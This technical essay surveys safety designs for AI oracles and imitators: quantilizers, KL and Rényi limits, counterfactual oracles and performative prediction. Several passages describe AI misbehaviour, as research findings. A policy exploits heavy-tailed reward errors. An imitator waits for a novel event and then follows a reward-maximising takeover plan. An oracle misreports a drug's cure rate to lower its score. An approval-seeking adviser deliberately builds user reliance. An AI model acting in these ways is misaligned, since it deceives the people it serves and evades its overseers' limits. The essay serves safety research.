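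The counting bound is the special case where all 2^k messages are equally likely under γ and the AI picks the best one, so that q = 1/2^k. Taylor's version replaces the random message with a human one. The factor then depends on how selective the AI is rather than how much it writes, so a ten-bit limit can apply to a whole report. However, the AI has to pick at random among the best reports.

The guarantee is only as good as γ, the trusted distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, asks where such a distribution would come from and how anyone would choose an acceptable level of risk. It also warns that q is adjustable, and that lowering it seems to improve performance while the risk grows, possibly until a sudden failure. A quantilizer also has no special reason to build other quantilizers. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will avoid handing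 its work to an unrestricted AI if doing so is very unlikely under γ. That helps if γ describes a dam engineer, but less if it describes a programmer who often hands work to other software.

Taylor herself pointed out a further difficulty, which arises when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. Suppose each of a central banker's decisions is as likely to cost the economy $1 billion as to save it $1 billion. Her expected harm is $500 million per decision, although on average the savings cancel it. For a quantilizer that samples from the best 1% of her decisions, the bound on expected harm is $50 billion. This bound is uninformative because no decision can cost more than $1 billion, and the savings are no longer guaranteed to cancel the harm.

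### Picking the best of n samples

Engineers seldom have a ranked list of everything a person might write. It is easier to draw n samples from an imitation of the person, score them and keep the best. A page y can be chosen only if it is among the samples, which happens with probability at most n × H(y). Best-of-n sampling therefore has the same kind of cap as a quantilizer, with n in place of 1/q.

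Its KL divergence, the average departure in bits, is a little lower than log₂ n. Give each possible page a rank u between 0 and 1, where 0.9 means that it beats 90% of the imitation's pages. A single sample is equally likely to have any rank, and the best of n has rank u with density n u^(n−1). This density is also the ratio P/H. The average of its natural logarithm is

ln n + (n − 1) × average of ln u = ln n − (n − 1)/n

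because ln u averages −1/n for the best of n samples. The unit here is the nat, which equals 1.44 bits. For n = 1,024 the result is 5.93 nats, or 8.56 bits. The very best page becomes 1,024 times as likely, a departure of ten bits, but the winner is usually not quite the very best.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If there are only two possible answers, equally likely, picking the best of 1,024 samples can't depart by more than one bit. The formula is nearly exact when the same answer is unlikely to appear twice among the samples. For 1,024 samples, the error is below 0.01 bits if no answer has a probability above one in a billion.

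Selecting from only a few samples already helps a lot. Beirami and colleagues show that the best of n samples beats a fresh sample at most n/(n + 1) of the time. The best of four can therefore win up to 80% of the time, while its KL divergence from the person's distribution stays below one bit and its expected harm is at most four times the person's.

### What an average in bits leaves out

The 8.56 bits are an average, and a limit on the average is far weaker than a limit on the largest ratio. Consider an AI that behaves exactly like the engineer except that it raises the probability of a disaster from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻³. Its KL divergence from her is

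0.001 × log₂(10⁻³ / 10⁻¹²) + 0.999 × log₂(0.999) ≈ 0.03 bits

The disaster has become a billion times as likely, which is a departure of 30 bits, but those 30 bits have a weight of only 1/1000.

Rényi divergences, a family of measures with an adjustable "order", lie between the average and the maximum. Order 1 is KL divergence, order 2 is the logarithm of the squared ratio averaged over the person's behaviour, and infinite order depends only on the largest ratio. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives bounds for best-of-n sampling at every order. The table shows these alongside the AI that makes the disaster more likely.

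| Measure of departure | Best of 1,024 samples | Disaster raised from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (order 1) | 8.56 bits | 0.03 bits |
| Order 2 | 9.00 bits | 19.9 bits |
| Largest ratio (infinite order) | 10 bits | 29.9 bits |

KL divergence makes the best of 1,024 samples look some 300 times worse, although it could raise the probability of the same disaster only to about one in a billion. If a regulator allowed every AI 8.56 bits of KL divergence, an AI that spent it all on the disaster could cause it 23% of the time. A limit of nine bits at order 2 would hold the disaster to about one in 44,000, by an inequality in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026):

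rise in probability ≤ √(C − 1) × √(κ(1 − κ))

Here κ is the original probability of the disaster and C is the average squared ratio.

A KL limit gives some protection against rare events. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that misbehaviour stays rare if it was rare to begin with and the KL limit is small. But the protection improves very slowly as the trusted person becomes safer. If her own risk of disaster were 10⁻²⁴ instead of 10⁻¹², the same 0.03-bit limit would still let the AI raise it to about 0.0004. Under a cap on the ratio, the AI's worst-case risk would fall by the same factor of a trillion as hers.

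### KL limits in the training of language models

Developers use KL limits mainly to protect against mistakes in the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns from people's judgments to score answers, and a language model then trains to earn high scores. To keep the model from exploiting errors in the scores, developers have it maximise

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ base model)

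where the base model is the version before this training and β sets the strength of the penalty. This does help. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a model that trained on an ordinary reward model performed much better with the penalty than without it. The penalty became unnecessary when the reward model gave deliberately pessimistic scores.

However, the penalty doesn't separate good answers from bad ones with the same score. The ideal result of this training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the total to 1. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves that answers with equal rewards therefore keep their relative odds. If a fifth of the base model's full-mark answers to a programming problem cheat the tests, a fifth of the full-mark answers will still cheat after training, and full-mark answers will be more common.

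In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) identified a more serious failure. They split the measured reward into an answer's true value and an error. They proved that if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, some policy can earn an arbitrarily high average measured reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model.

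The construction makes enormous errors slightly more common. Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. Raising the chance of an error above one million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁴ adds at least 100 points to the average reward and increases the divergence from the base model by only 0.0045 bits. Raising the chance of an error above one billion to 10⁻⁷ adds the same 100 points with a divergence of 0.0000065 bits. The answers that earn these points need not be better than the base model's. "Goodhart" refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful when it becomes a target.

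If the chance of an error above t is e⁻ᵗ instead, the trick fails, because larger errors become rarer as fast as they become more rewarding. Adding 100 points takes about 144 bits, however large the errors are. This is the main argument for KL limits. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true value and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then gradually relaxing the penalty raises the true value without limit.

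They looked for heavy tails in two reward models available at the time and found no clear sign of them. The scores from one, Starling 7B-alpha, were roughly bell-shaped across 16,000 answers from a Llama 2 chat model. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring string 1% of the time would have added about 19 bits of divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.02.

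The assumption that error is independent of value is harder to defend. For example, a reward model might score very good and very bad answers exactly but make large random errors on mediocre ones. Neither the errors nor the true values have heavy tails, but the highest scores go to mediocre answers that were overrated by chance, so selecting for high scores yields mediocre answers. Kwa and colleagues suspect that such a link between error and value explains why answers got worse as training went on in earlier experiments. Developers can rule out heavy tails by capping the reward, but a cap also creates errors. If a trading AI's penalty is capped at one point and an ordinary bad day already reaches the cap, the AI has no more incentive to avoid ruin than to avoid a bad day.

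### Replacing the average with a stricter measure

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) later proved, in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, that any fixed Rényi limit of order above 1 keeps the average measured reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. They also proved that best-of-n sampling stays under control with these rewards.

The ideal policy changes as well. Under a Rényi limit of order α, it drops every answer whose reward r is below a threshold t and multiplies the probability of each of the others by a number proportional to

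(r − t)^(1/(α−1))

As α grows, the exponent approaches zero and every answer above the threshold gets the same boost, which turns the policy into a quantilizer.

Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model on scores made heavy-tailed by raising them to powers as high as ten. They evaluated the results with a stronger reward model that was not used in training. With higher orders, the training score and the stronger model's score rose together more consistently than with KL divergence. Higher orders also did better against attacks that use unusual text to exploit a reward model's weaknesses. Because the heavy tails in the main experiment were artificial, it shows what the limits do when such tails exist, but not how often such tails occur.

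A stricter measure still counts useful departures along with harmful ones. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested this in gridworlds where an agent could either improve on a safe starting policy or cheat. The penalty depended on how much the agent changed which situations it visited. Only about a quarter of the cases had a penalty weight that ranked the honest improvement above both the starting policy and the cheating. Measuring the change by squared ratios instead of KL divergence hardly helped.

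### The person and the prediction of the person

All these guarantees refer to a trusted person, but engineers have only a model that predicts what the person would do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, showed how much this matters. (Two of them, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, had earlier helped design the sealed room with the operator.)

KL divergences don't add up as distances do. An engineer might never open the floodgates without a warning, while a model trained on her records assigns a 1% chance to her doing so because the records aren't enough to exclude it. The model is still a good one, since her KL divergence from it is only 0.015 bits. An AI that copies the model exactly has zero KL divergence from it, but the AI opens the gates without a warning 1% of the time, so its KL divergence from the engineer is infinite.

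The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal predictor that considers every computable hypothesis about the person and favours simpler ones, halving the weight for each extra bit of program length. For any hypothesis about how the engineer behaves, there is a variant that agrees with it until some event that has never happened before, then predicts that she will do whatever earns the most reward. If describing the event and the new behaviour takes D extra bits, the variant starts with at least 2^(−D) times the weight of the original. Her records can't change this ratio, because both hypotheses have made the same predictions so far.

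An AI can therefore wait for the event and then maximise reward for ever, while departing from the trusted human by at most D bits in total, however long it continues. More records help only because more of the simple events have then already happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

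Capping the largest ratio gives much better protection here than limiting an average. If the predictor gives the takeover plan a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, a KL limit of ten bits lets the AI follow it about 10% of the time, while a cap of 1,024 on the ratio limits that probability to 2⁻⁹⁰. But if the plan is simple enough for the predictor to give it a probability of one in 1,000, the cap doesn't rule it out either.

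Real language models are not ideal predictors, so Cohen and colleagues ran an experiment with Mixtral, a model from 2023. An AI played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral played the student and served as the base model. They allowed the teacher a fixed total KL divergence from Mixtral in each conversation, either 10 or 20 nats (14 or 29 bits).

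With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program treated silence as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few empty replies. After those, Mixtral assigned a higher probability to further silence, so staying silent used almost none of the remaining budget. With 10 nats, the teacher stayed silent only part of the time. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 chose the untrained model's over the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time and over the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time.

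If a behaviour adds ten nats of divergence, the base model would show it about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human teachers would respond to a remark like "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence. The experiment shows that after an AI has diverged enough to push a predictor into an unusual pattern, it can continue that pattern with little further divergence. It doesn't test the theorem's claim about reward-maximising plans, since the silence was simple for other reasons.

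The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which considers every hypothesis about the person that is still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three hypotheses assign probabilities of 2%, 1% and 0% to opening the floodgates, the imitator assigns 0%. If one of these hypotheses is true, the imitator is never more likely than the real person to take a given action, so a KL limit relative to the imitator also holds relative to the person. The imitator's probabilities add up to less than 1, and the AI asks for help with the remaining probability. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

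Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, offer a related method that needs only several existing models. It draws an answer from one of them at random and accepts it with probability

average of the s lowest probabilities / average of all the probabilities

where the probabilities are those that the different models give that answer. After R rejections it gives no answer. In each round, the chance of producing a particular answer is the average of its s lowest probabilities, so over R rounds the risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. Nobody has to know which models those are. With R = 10, the answer can also leak at most log₂ 11, or 3.5 bits, of hidden information. The weakness is that two safe models may rarely give the same long text similar probabilities, and then the method mostly stays silent.

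### A long series of outputs

As with the counting bound, the factors multiply over a series of outputs if harm depends on their combination. A quantilizer with q = 1/10 that makes ten decisions can make a particular series 10¹⁰ times as likely as the person would. Say an engineer opens her weekly memo with "Dear all" half the time and "Hello all" the other half. An AI that writes the memos can choose the greeting each week without making either greeting more than twice as likely as she would, and over 50 weeks it can spell out a 50-bit password.

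KL divergence adds up over a series of outputs, so small figures per output are misleading. Suppose a person has a 10⁻¹² chance of causing a disaster with each output. An AI imitating her can raise that chance to one in a thousand with a KL divergence of only 0.03 bits per output. Over 1,000 outputs, the AI has a 63% chance of causing a disaster, compared with one in a billion for the person. In the Mixtral experiment, longer conversations with the same total budget had a lower KL divergence per word, but the 20-nat teacher was silent for a larger share of them. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total KL divergence.

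A limit on the total also lets the AI choose when to depart from the engineer. Under a limit of 8.56 bits for its whole working life, an AI could write memos indistinguishable from hers for 20 years and then have a 23% chance of causing the disaster that she would cause with probability 10⁻¹².

Designers could instead apply the cap on the ratio to the whole series, by having the AI quantilize over complete plans for its working life. A cap of 1,024 would then limit the probability of that disaster to about one in a billion. But the AI could reliably achieve only what the engineer would have achieved in at least one in 1,024 possible careers.

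## Answers that change what they predict

An AI that imitates a trusted engineer may still gain from influencing the people who read its reports. Armstrong and O'Rourke wanted an oracle that gains nothing from influencing its readers, whatever it writes. Their counterfactual oracle, published alongside the low-bandwidth oracle, can earn a reward only when no one reads its answer.

### A reward for unread answers

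Each time the oracle answers, there is a small chance, say one in 100, of what Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. In an erasure, a machine hides the answer from everyone, waits to see what happens and scores the answer against the outcome. In the other 99 cases, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read the answer afterwards. If F is the quantity they asked about and o is the oracle's answer, the reward is

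R = S(F, o) after an erasure, and R = 0 otherwise

Here S is a proper scoring rule, a formula whose expected value is highest when forecasters report what they really expect. A common choice is minus the squared error, −(F − o)². Its expected value is

−(variance of F) − (mean of F − o)²

where the mean and variance are those of a world in which nobody reads the answer. The answer can't affect either of them in that world, so the oracle does best by reporting the mean, which makes the last term zero.

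Other scores can reward exaggeration. Suppose a dam has a 70% chance of holding, and the oracle's score is the probability it gave to the event that occurs. An honest report of 70% scores 0.58 on average, but claiming certainty that the dam will hold scores 0.70. With the squared error, where lower is better, the honest report averages 0.21 and the claim of certainty averages 0.30.

An answer's effect on its readers cannot change the reward, so a ten-page answer gives the oracle no more reason to manipulate anyone than a "yes" or "no" does, and Armstrong and O'Rourke set no limit on length. People can also ask many questions at once and add up the scores. But this design protects people only if the oracle maximises the reward its designers defined, whereas the counting bound holds for an AI with any aims.

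### What erasures cost

An erasure can do serious harm, for example by keeping a flood warning from the people in a valley. It also works only if people don't ask another oracle the same question afterwards. If the first oracle expected this, it would predict a world in which they read the other oracle's answer.

In the comments on *Oracle paper*, a reader suggested that the oracle could instead assume that people will never see any of its answers. Armstrong replied that so many erasures in a row would be extremely unlikely. If one answer in 100 is erased, the chance of five erasures in a row is one in ten billion. He also said that so many erasures would probably frustrate the person asking and make them behave strangely. The oracle would then base every answer on that odd world. He preferred to make erasures rarer.

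Rarer erasures, however, leave less room for faults in the shutdown. Suppose an honest answer earns one point after an erasure. A manipulative answer earns nothing after an erasure, but it earns one point if the shutdown fails and people read the answer, because it gets the oracle released. Manipulation then has the higher expected score roughly when a failed shutdown is more likely than an erasure. If erasures happen one time in 100, the shutdown can fail almost 1% of the time before the oracle has a reason to manipulate its readers, but if they happen one time in a million, it can fail only about one time in a million.

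The scoring machine must also be able to find out the right answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has an incentive to answer accurately only if people test the treatment after an erasure. The design is therefore much better suited to predicting next month's rainfall than to predicting whether a new constitution would keep a country peaceful for a century. It offers no reward for accuracy on questions that nobody can ever check.

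### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on 26 imaginary companies, whose profits without a forecast range from 0 to 25. If the public reads a forecast, investors and customers react to it, and

profit = 0.7 × (profit without a forecast) + 0.6 × forecast

A company that would have earned 6 therefore earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 once people read a forecast of 6.

A small neural network learned to forecast the profit of any named company, training only on forecasts that were erased. Its average squared error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on published ones. Under the formula, a perfect forecast of a company's profit with no forecast published is too low by 30% of that profit once it is published, which gives an average squared error of about 19 across the 26 companies. More training can't reduce this error, because the network is already correctly predicting profits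 for the case where no forecast is published. The forecasts still rank the companies correctly, so an investor who only wants the most profitable one can rely on them.

A forecast x that remains correct after publication must satisfy x = 4.2 + 0.6x, so x = 10.5. Heitzig (2026) argues in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* that this is the kind of answer people need. A counterfactual oracle's answer rests on the premise that nobody would read it, and anyone who reads the answer knows that premise is false.

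For a warning, though, people may want to know what would happen if the answer were never given. Suppose a flood would kill 900 people if nobody warned them. If they hear a forecast of 900 deaths and leave the valley, nobody dies, and the forecast turns out wrong because people used it to escape.

The premise also covers only one oracle's answer. Suppose two companies run identical counterfactual oracles and both publish forecasts of the same firm's profit. When an erasure hides one forecast, the public almost always still reads the other, so each oracle predicts 4.2 + 0.6x, where x is the other's forecast. Because the oracles are identical, both settle on 10.5, the self-confirming forecast, even though each is rewarded only when nobody reads its own answer.

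### Forecasts that remain correct after publication

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls a model stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. For the company above, the stable forecast is 10.5.

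Developers can reach a stable point without looking for one, simply by retraining a model on the latest data. If they publish 6 and observe 7.8, they publish 7.8 next time and observe 8.88, then 9.53, and so on. Each round removes 40% of the remaining distance to 10.5. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining always converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

Here ε is how far the data can move for each unit of change in the model, γ is the smallest curvature of the error measure, and β limits how quickly the slope of that measure can change. For a single forecast with squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. In the company example, ε is 0.6. If the public added 1.2 times the forecast to profits instead of 0.6 times, the published figures would grow without limit, starting with 6, 11.4, 17.9 and 25.7.

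Sometimes no stable point exists. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give the example of a government that orders social distancing if the forecast chance of a Covid-19 wave is above 50%. In their simplified version, distancing always prevents the wave, which otherwise always comes. Any forecast above 50% therefore prevents the wave, and any other forecast lets it happen, so no single number can be right.

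Their remedy is to forecast the result of each action separately, predicting a wave without distancing and no wave with it. These forecasts stay correct whatever the government decides, as long as they affect the wave only through that decision.

But rewarding accuracy can still encourage an oracle to lie, because people observe the result of only the action they choose. Suppose drug A cures half of patients and drug B cures one in ten. The expected squared error of an honest forecast is 0.25 for A and 0.09 for B, since B's outcomes are easier to predict. An oracle can therefore lower its expected error by reporting that A cures only 5%. The doctor then chooses B, and nobody discovers the lie about A. Boeken and colleagues describe ways to prevent this, such as tying the oracle's score to how well the decision turns out for the person who makes it.

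### Several answers that would all come true

A forecast can also have more than one stable value. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability p that a bank will suffer a run. Readers then decide whether to withdraw their money, and the true probability becomes

p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

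Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each come true if published. An oracle free to pick any of them has log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of influence over the bank without publishing a wrong forecast.

If the AI earns its reward from published forecasts, it may do best with a false one. Forecasts of 10% and 90% each have an average squared error of 0.09. Announcing that a run is certain makes a run 94.6% likely, so the average error is only 0.054, the lowest of any forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast almost never matches the probability it produces. If the forecast's influence is limited, they can design scores that bring the two as close as they like for yes/no questions, but this is impossible for questions with more than two outcomes.

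A counterfactual oracle has no incentive to start a run. If the chance of a run without a forecast is 20%, the oracle reports 20%, and publishing that forecast lowers the chance to about 16%.

Heitzig proposes removing the oracle's choice by having it report a set of values determined by a fixed rule. In the simplest version, the answer is a range. One end is the outcome without a forecast, and the other is the stable point that repeated forecasting would reach from that outcome. For the company, the range is 6 to 10.5. The oracle then has zero bits of choice, although the answer still influences its readers.

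The rule can miss possibilities or produce very wide answers. In Heitzig's example of a start-up, forecasts of a 10%, 80% or 90% chance of success would each be accurate if given. Without any forecast, the chance is 40%. The narrowest version of his answer includes 10% but leaves out 80% and 90%. A version that includes all three runs from 10% to 90%, which gives the founder very little information.

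In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a way to keep an AI indifferent to its effects without using erasures. They would train a predictor on a fixed collection of data, so that the consequences of its answers can't influence its training. People could ask it what would happen if somebody published a given forecast, treating publication as an intervention in the sense of Pearl's do(). Separate software would then choose which forecast to release, using rules that people can inspect. The AI would therefore not choose between several stable forecasts, but somebody would still have to write the rules. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to build the system that prepares the data, and their safety argument doesn't cover people who use an honest predictor to cause harm.

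### When a correct forecast does harm

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the only stable point, the one model that would not change if retrained on the data its own predictions help produce, can be the worst model of all. Developers may therefore be wrong to take it as a good sign when a model's forecasts keep coming true.

In a simple case of their example, a firm's staff always sell three quarters of the forecast amount. The firm's loss is half the squared forecasting error minus half the squared sales, both in millions, so accurate forecasts and high sales both lower it. If the firm forecasts 2 million, it sells 1.5 million, and its loss is −1. After retraining on that result, it forecasts 1.5 million and sells about 1.1 million, and its loss rises to −0.56. With further retraining, the forecasts become more accurate as sales shrink towards zero,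 where the forecast is perfect and the loss is at its maximum.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar failure at a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to every patient with a certain advanced cancer. To spare some patients the side effects, the hospital starts treating only those a model expects to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. Suppose that when everyone was treated, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing ones survived for six months, and that survival in the fast-growing group now drops to 20%. The model then separates survivors from non-survivors better than before, because the hospital is withholding radiotherapy from the patients it would have helped most.

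Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, for simple treatment rules of this kind, a model has not changed outcomes if its probabilities match survival rates both before and after doctors start using it. A useful model of this kind should therefore make some of its own predictions wrong.

Even an arbitrary forecast can come to look accurate. In an experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 people faced the same choice in five rounds. After each round they saw the AI's prediction, their own choice and the result. The AI predicted in the same way throughout, but its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because people changed their behaviour. Anyone who looked only at the accuracy could have concluded that the AI was improving.

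According to *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, a forecast can fulfil itself only if people believe it enough to act on it and their actions can affect the outcome. People may also be unable to tell whether the forecast changed the outcome. If doctors stop treating a patient because a model predicts death, and the patient dies, the prediction looks correct, but nobody learns whether treatment would have helped.

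### An accurate signal that stops the tests

Accurate advice can also do harm by replacing something better. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) model a doctor who can run tests before deciding whether to treat a patient. Of every ten patients, one is severely ill and gains 3 points from treatment, three are low-risk and gain 1, and six lose 3 because they have a condition that makes treatment harmful. More informative tests cost more.

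The AI sends one of two messages, "severe" or "not severe", and is always right. If the message is "severe", the doctor treats the patient. If it is "not severe", treatment would harm two thirds of the remaining patients, and further tests could at most identify the low-risk patients, who gain only a little. So the doctor stops testing and treats none of them.

| Average per patient | Doctor's own tests | AI's signal |
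|---|---|---|
| Severe patients treated | 86% | 100% |
| Low-risk patients treated | 44% | 0% |
| Patients harmed by treatment who receive it | 1.4% | 0% |
| Benefit from treatment | 0.364 | 0.300 |
| Cost of tests | 0.244 | 0 |
| Net value | 0.120 | 0.300 |

The benefit from treatment falls by 17.6%, but the net value more than doubles because the doctor no longer pays for tests. The AI therefore helps the doctor but leaves patients as a group worse off.

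Counting bits does not reveal this. The AI's signal carries 0.47 bits about the patient's condition, while the tests it replaces carry 0.35. But the tests mostly indicate whether to treat, which is the decision that matters to the patient. An AI that knew each patient's condition could send "treat" or "don't treat" over the same one-bit channel and raise the benefit to 0.6, twice what the "severe" signal achieves.

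Chen and colleagues prove that advice can't lower the benefit in this way when there are only two possible conditions, whatever the treatments and payoffs. It can when there are three conditions. The doctor in their model is perfectly rational and the numbers are invented, so the example shows that the harm is possible but not how common it is. The researchers recommend that hospitals and other users record whether follow-up tests become rarer after they start using an AI, as well as whether its advice is accurate.

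### Advice that an opponent also reads

The effect of an answer also depends on who else reads it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which a treasure lies in one of two places, and a defender and an attacker each choose one to search. If only one of them chooses correctly, that player gets the whole treasure. Otherwise they split it. Without advice, each expects half. If an oracle tells only the defender where the treasure is, the defender expects three quarters, a gain of one quarter. If the oracle announces the place publicly, both players go there and each gets half, so the defender gains nothing from the same true bit.

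Mattsson and colleagues prove a more general result for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and neither can work out the best strategy alone. If an oracle always publishes the defender's best strategy, an attacker who is at least as good at calculating as the defender can solve a set of linear equations to find their own best strategy, and so play perfectly too. Mattsson and colleagues assume that the oracle can't tell the two players apart, so developers could avoid the problem by checking who is using it.

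The oracle can help the defender by holding back part of the truth. Another of their games has four equally likely situations. Knowing the situation helps only the defender in two of them and only the attacker in the other two. If the oracle always reveals the situation, the defender still expects half the total. If it reveals the situation only when that helps the defender, the defender expects three quarters.

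But an oracle can't always stay silent safely. Suppose a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker who doesn't know which chooses a minor attack. An oracle on the defender's side will reveal when the defender is strong, because this deters the attacker. The attacker then learns to treat silence as a sign of weakness and responds to it with a major attack. In Mattsson and colleagues' example, the oracle lowers the defender's expected payoff from 2 to −3.5, even though it never lies.

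A counterfactual oracle can't tailor its answers to such readers, because its reward doesn't depend on them. It therefore has no reason to manipulate people, but also no reason to keep a dangerous truth from them. If somebody asks which of 1,000 compounds is the most poisonous, and a laboratory can check the answer after an erasure, the oracle earns its reward by naming the right one.

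## An adviser whose influence grows with use

A counterfactual oracle gets no reward for pleasing its readers, but developers train many AI assistants partly on user approval. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, works out what such an adviser could do to a reader over a long relationship. His first example is a person who asks an AI for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later can no longer work out the route alone. The driver's goals haven't changed, and no single answer did any harm.

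The model describes the reader's reliance by one number, ε, the share of behaviour that follows the advice. In each round the oracle sends a message m. With probability ε the reader does what it recommends, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Reliance then changes:

new ε = (1 − δ) ε + η(m) (1 − ε)

Here η(m) is how strongly message m builds reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades. Flattering or engaging messages have a high η. Suppose a reader follows 20% of the advice, η is 0.1 and δ is 0.05. One message raises reliance to 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 27%. If the oracle sends a message like this every round, reliance approaches η/(η + δ), or two thirds.

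The counting bound and the theorems on control take the reader's reactions as given. In Oberman's model, the oracle's messages change those reactions.

### What the reader can still guarantee

Oberman measures a person's power by how much they could secure if the oracle did its worst. For a utility function u, a situation x and a level of reliance ε,

W(x, ε) = max over the person's plans of [min over the oracle's messages of the expected total of u]

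Each round is worth between 0 and 1 and counts γ times as much as the round before, where γ is less than 1. The total is at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 when γ = 0.95. The person's plan can't depend on the messages, which affect behaviour only when the person obeys them.

The measure doesn't require assumptions about which goals people are likely to have, because it gives a separate value for each goal. Oberman rejects empowerment for this purpose because it doesn't measure how much people can still get of what they want.

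An oracle reduces this guarantee even if it always recommends what the reader was going to do anyway. The reader's life goes on as before, but a reader who has come to follow 40% of the advice couldn't resist that 40% if the oracle's recommendations changed. Oberman takes this view of freedom from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who held that people are unfree if someone else can interfere with them at will, even if that never happens.

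The oracle's power is the largest total variation distance it can create between what happens with its advice and what would happen on the reader's default course. In one round this is at most ε. Oberman counts the reader's actions as well as their results, because otherwise an oracle that took over someone's work without changing the outcome would seem powerless. The measure counts the ability to cause damage as power, which suits a threat assessment. But it doesn't distinguish trivial changes from equally probable catastrophic ones, a weakness it shares with counting bits.

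The main limit on the reader's loss is

value attainable alone − W(x, ε) ≤ ε / (1 − γ)²

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) accounts for the oracle being able to divert the reader in every round, and the other for the possibility that each diversion spoils all later rounds. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 5%, the reader could lose up to 5 points out of 10. Once ε reaches 1 − γ, here 10%, the bound equals the total and provides no guarantee.

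### When building reliance pays

Oberman's oracle maximises approval. In each round it earns

q(m) + αε

where q(m) is the approval for the content of the message. The second term assumes that readers who already defer to the oracle question its answers less and rate them higher. In each round, the oracle can give its most helpful answer, which doesn't affect reliance, or send a reliance-building message, which earns c less approval.

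A reliance-building message raises ε by η(1 − ε), and this is worth αη(1 − ε) in every later round. If reliance doesn't fade, the message pays for itself when

γ αη (1 − ε) / (1 − γ) > c

For a reader who starts with no reliance, this means that γ must exceed a patience threshold,

γ* = c / (αη + c)

As reliance grows, less of the reader's behaviour remains to be won over, and the oracle stops once ε reaches

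1 − c(1 − γ) / (αηγ)

With α = 1 and c = η = 0.1, the threshold for γ is 0.5. An oracle with γ = 0.55 sends two reliance-building messages, which bring reliance to 19%, and gives helpful answers from then on. It sends them at the start so that it benefits from the added reliance for longer. With a higher γ, the oracle stops building reliance later, once reliance reaches 33% for γ = 0.6, 89% for γ = 0.9 and 99% for γ = 0.99.

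If reliance fades, the threshold is slightly higher and the oracle has to keep rebuilding reliance. Oberman has no formula for the stopping point in that case, but he calculated several examples. In one, with η = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the oracle never stops sending reliance-building messages, and reliance settles at two thirds.

### Fifteen rounds and sixteen

In Oberman's smallest example, a person chooses in each round between a hard task they value and an easy alternative. Say a student can solve a problem, worth 1, or copy the solution, worth 0. Alone, the student always solves it. The oracle can send a helpful message that recommends copying, a reliance-building message that also recommends copying, or a message that recommends solving the problem. The oracle is rewarded for approval, and its reward does not depend directly on whether the student copies.

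Let α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, with no fading, and suppose reliance returns to zero at the end of each session. A reliance-building message in the first round costs 0.1 and adds 0.01 to the approval in each later round. In a session of 15 rounds it returns

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) = 0.097

which is less than it costs. A sixteenth round raises the return to 0.102, so the message now pays.

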